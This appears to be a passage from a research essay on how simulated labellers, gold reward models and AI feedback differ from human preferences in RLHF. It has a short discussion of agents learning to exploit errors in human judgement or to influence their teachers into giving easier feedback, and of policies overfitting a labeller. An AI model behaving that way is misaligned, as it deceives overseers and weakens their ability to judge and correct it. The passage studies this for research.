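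A program that reads the reward directly has no interface, so experiments with it cannot measure any of this. It also always has a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes have only a weak preference that depends on context, and sometimes have none but answer because someone asked. More labels average out random mistakes around a settled preference, but if people had no preference, the average may mostly reflect the wording of the question or the order of the options.

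### Faults that few people notice

People also overlook things, such as a subtle error in a well-written response that would take ten minutes to check. A fuller form of Xing's model of inattention also allows for a default preference, η, for example for a familiar format. The log-odds of choosing A are then

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward that a careful person would find, and β is how much of it the labeller notices. All three rows below predict that 60% of people will choose A.

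| Situation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and people notice | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| B has a serious fault that few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A and B are equally good, but A has a familiar format | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Xing proved that no method can determine from labels alone which of these explanations is correct. A Bradley–Terry learner treats every row as a reward difference of 0.4.

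In most simulations, only the first row can occur. A simulated labeller with full attention would catch the serious fault 98% of the time, so an even split always means that the options are about equally good. A method that discards evenly split pairs would lose little in such a test, but with human labellers it might discard the comparisons that most need a careful look.

Collecting more labels on those pairs, or choosing pairs more cleverly, does not make people more attentive. Giving them more time or a tool for checking facts might help, and response times could help identify the pairs where they need it. In the experiment where people judged the angles of bars, they took an average of 2.2 seconds to answer when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, about 350 times as much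 as the label did. That task was much simpler than judging a chatbot, so the same pattern would need to be tested there.

Direct evidence from chatbot labels is weaker. Xing found a statistically significant inconsistency in Chatbot Arena votes (p = 0.008), but it was not significant when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

Li and colleagues' simulated labellers make errors that depend on the two clips, which comes closer to simulating inattention than flipping labels at random. Researchers still need data from people to know which faults they miss.

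### Whose preferences?

A simulated labeller with one reward function represents one person, or a group in complete agreement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful qualifications.

Those percentages could describe two different groups. Everyone might have the same mild preference for directness, with a reward difference of 0.4. Or 60% might strongly prefer directness, with a difference of 4, and the other 40% might feel just as strongly the other way. Both groups choose the direct answer about 60% of the time, and a standard reward model learns a difference of about 0.4 from either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* makes the general point that disagreement only shrinks the gap between two scores.

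Policy training then turns a small gap in reward into a large difference in how often each kind of answer appears. Suppose the starting policy gives direct and qualified answers equally often, and training uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. With a reward gap of 0.4, the best policy under that penalty gives direct answers about 55 times as often as qualified ones (e^(0.4/0.1)), or 98% of the time. Nobody in the group with a mild preference minds this much, but 40% of people in the divided group nearly always get an answer they strongly dislike.

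Researchers can simulate disagreement between raters if they specify how the raters differ. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses three groups of 20 simulated raters. One group prefers short answers, one prefers detailed answers and one prefers technical answers, and raters follow their group's preference 80–85% of the time. The study trained on three quarters of the raters and tested on the rest, which checks whether a method works for people who gave no training labels. This is a sensible way to compare methods for handling conflicting preferences.

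Three equal groups that differ mainly in the length of answer they prefer cannot represent the complexity of real disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes several sources of disagreement, including ambiguous questions and differences in values, and cites PRISM's finding, from 1,500 people in 75 countries, that preferences depend on context.

Disagreement also makes it unclear what the experiment should measure. A policy could aim for the highest average satisfaction, aim for the best result for the least satisfied group, or adapt to each user. Which method does best can depend on the aim. The researcher has to choose an aim before the simulator can produce a score, and simulation cannot settle that choice because it is a value judgement.

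Labels alone may not contain enough information to model the disagreement either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives each response an average reward and a variance, and proves that comparisons cannot determine both. It therefore adds coarse quality labels from other reward models or language models. This worked better than existing methods on four datasets with divided opinions, but the models that supply the added labels may be biased toward one side.

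### Goals without a reward function

RLHF is meant for goals that are hard to write down as a reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues give the examples of driving through a busy city and helping in a household. Researchers can only test a method with an oracle on tasks that already have a reward function, so these tests cover the tasks that need human feedback least.

A written reward is also likely to be easier to learn. The reward for a walking robot might depend on its speed and the height of its torso, which a small network can learn from a few hundred labels. Considerate driving depends on what other people expect, and covering the situations that matter may take many more examples. Good label efficiency on the walking task is therefore weak evidence of how many labels the driving task would need.

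Oracles also have better information than people, because an oracle reads the exact position of every joint from the simulator while a person watches a video. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a debate about whether agents trained by people might learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to influence their teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. An oracle that calculates its answer from the true state doesn't make such errors and can't be influenced, so oracle tests can't show whether a method prevents either problem.

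When nobody can write down the goal, researchers need people to judge the finished policy as well as to provide the labels. Lee and colleagues' only evidence for their robot's backflip was a video. In a stronger test, new people would compare backflips from several methods without knowing which method produced which. This would need more labels, and they would have to come from people.

### Errors that the gold model passes on

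Because a gold reward model learns from human labels, it allows experiments on goals that nobody can express as a formula. It also has errors, and models trained on its labels tend to learn them.

Let h be the reward people would give a response, b the gold model's error, and e the additional error of the proxy trained on the gold model's labels. The gold score is h + b, and the proxy's score is h + b + e. Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Selecting responses by their proxy score then raises each part in proportion to its variance:

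| | Proxy score | Gold score | Reward people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on limited labels | +3.0 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Proxy that matches the gold model exactly | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |

In the first row, the proxy overstates the gain by 1.0, but the experiment detects only 0.5 of this. In the second row, unlimited labels have removed the proxy's additional error, so the experiment detects no gap, although people would see a gain of only 2.4. A study of label efficiency would suggest that enough labels solve the problem, because it can only detect errors that the gold model does not share.

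The problem is worse if the policy and the gold model share biases. Lambert notes that language models acting as judges tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models. This evidence is about judges, not gold reward models, but the same mechanism could easily apply when the policy and the gold model come from one family. In the DeepMind experiments, a simulator built on Gemini labelled responses from Gemma, another Google model. If both models favour certain phrasings, those phrasings would raise the win rate even if they didn't make the responses better.

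A judge from a different model family would catch some shared errors but miss those common to most language models, such as a preference for long answers. Researchers have to ask people to find those errors.

### When a result needs human labels

Critics of purely synthetic evaluation can point out that researchers rarely check their results with people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts. Kharyal and colleagues call this gap alarming, because methods tuned on simulated feedback may fail when human feedback is inconsistent and biased.

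One argument for simulated labels is that they have usually ranked methods the same way as human labels when the two were compared. In *AlpacaFarm*, methods finished in nearly the same order under both. Metcalf and colleagues also expected findings from simulated labels to hold with human labels for most of training.

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* also tests its method, SDP, with both simulated and human labels. SDP assigns the lowest possible reward to a set of poor behaviour and trains the reward model on it before collecting any labels. With simulated labels, SDP improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of task and algorithm and never made it significantly worse. Sixteen people then gave labels on two simple balancing tasks, and SDP again beat PEBBLE on both. On one of these tasks, human and simulated labels led to similar performance.

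Kharyal and colleagues' human study also supported the use of simulated feedback. Their simulated raters sorted clips into classes by fixed thresholds. The eight people in the study used anywhere from 4 to 12 classes and often rated clips with similar rewards differently. R4, the method being tested, still performed best, and it did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings.

Both successes come from the same laboratory at the University of Alberta, which each time compared its own method with a single competing method on simple tasks. In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, by contrast, the benefit of active selection disappeared when crowdworkers provided the labels.

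The two positions are easier to reconcile after considering why a method does better. SDP's advantage comes from behaviour that nobody has to label, so it should not depend much on who labels the rest. Active selection depends on the labeller's answers resolving the reward model's uncertainty, and a filter for wrong labels depends on what the wrong labels look like. If a method's advantage depends on how the labeller behaves, tests with a simulated labeller are weak evidence for it. This pattern fits the human tests described here, but there are too few to confirm it.

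A small human test is often feasible. The SDP study needed 19 sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours, with 40 or 48 labels per run. With seven or twelve people per task, a test can only reveal a large difference, so it is better suited to checking a claimed tenfold reduction in labels than a gain of two percentage points. It seems reasonable to develop methods in simulation, discard the poor ones there, and require a test like this before claiming that a method reduces the number of human labels needed.

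### When a model supplies the real labels

Sometimes the simulated labeller is the one a developer will actually use. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method for training language models after pretraining. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, and developers increasingly train on rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the criteria might be that the response suggests exactly five and that each comes from a different culture. A language model often writes the rubric, and another grades the response against it.

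If a developer tests a method with the same model, instructions and kinds of prompt that it will use in production, the condition holds automatically. The experiment then tests the production system directly, and its label counts don't have to be converted into equivalent numbers of human labels.

Needing fewer labels saves less money when an AI provides them. Cutting the number of labels from 200,000 to 20,000 saves $180,000 if human labels cost $1 each, but less than $1,800 if AI labels cost less than one cent each. The extra computing for active selection could use up much of that smaller saving. Synthetic results are therefore most reliable where saving labels matters least, although a slow and expensive AI labeller would make the savings more valuable.

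The AI labeller may not prefer what people prefer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. The earlier formulas allow a rough comparison. With n human labels on an evenly matched pair, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is 2/√n. If an AI labeller misjudges that difference by 0.2, unlimited AI labels are only as accurate as 100 human labels, and more than 100 human labels give a better estimate. This bias may partly explain why, in Banerjee and colleagues' equal-cost comparison, additional AI labels soon stopped helping and human labels caught up on helpfulness at higher spending.

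Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and adding human labels as a project grows. Some developers send difficult examples to people and the rest to a model. Developers can also use human labels to audit the AI labeller, although an audit only finds biases that somebody thought to look for. Suppose the AI labeller chooses the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time and people do so 50% of the time. About 200 human labels on such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and would cost a few hundred dollars.

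Constitutional AI moves much of the human contribution from labels to written principles. Anthropic has also experimented with letting outside groups write principles for its models. A model then interprets the principles in millions of particular cases. Two people who agree that an answer should be "helpful" may disagree about whether a given answer is, and the model's interpretation may match neither of theirs.

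To check whether people agree with the AI labeller, developers need people to compare responses from the trained policy without seeing which one the labeller chose. Comparisons of the starting policy's responses are less useful, because training makes the labeller's mistakes more common. If people and the labeller agreed before training but disagree afterwards, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the labeller in ways that people do not want.
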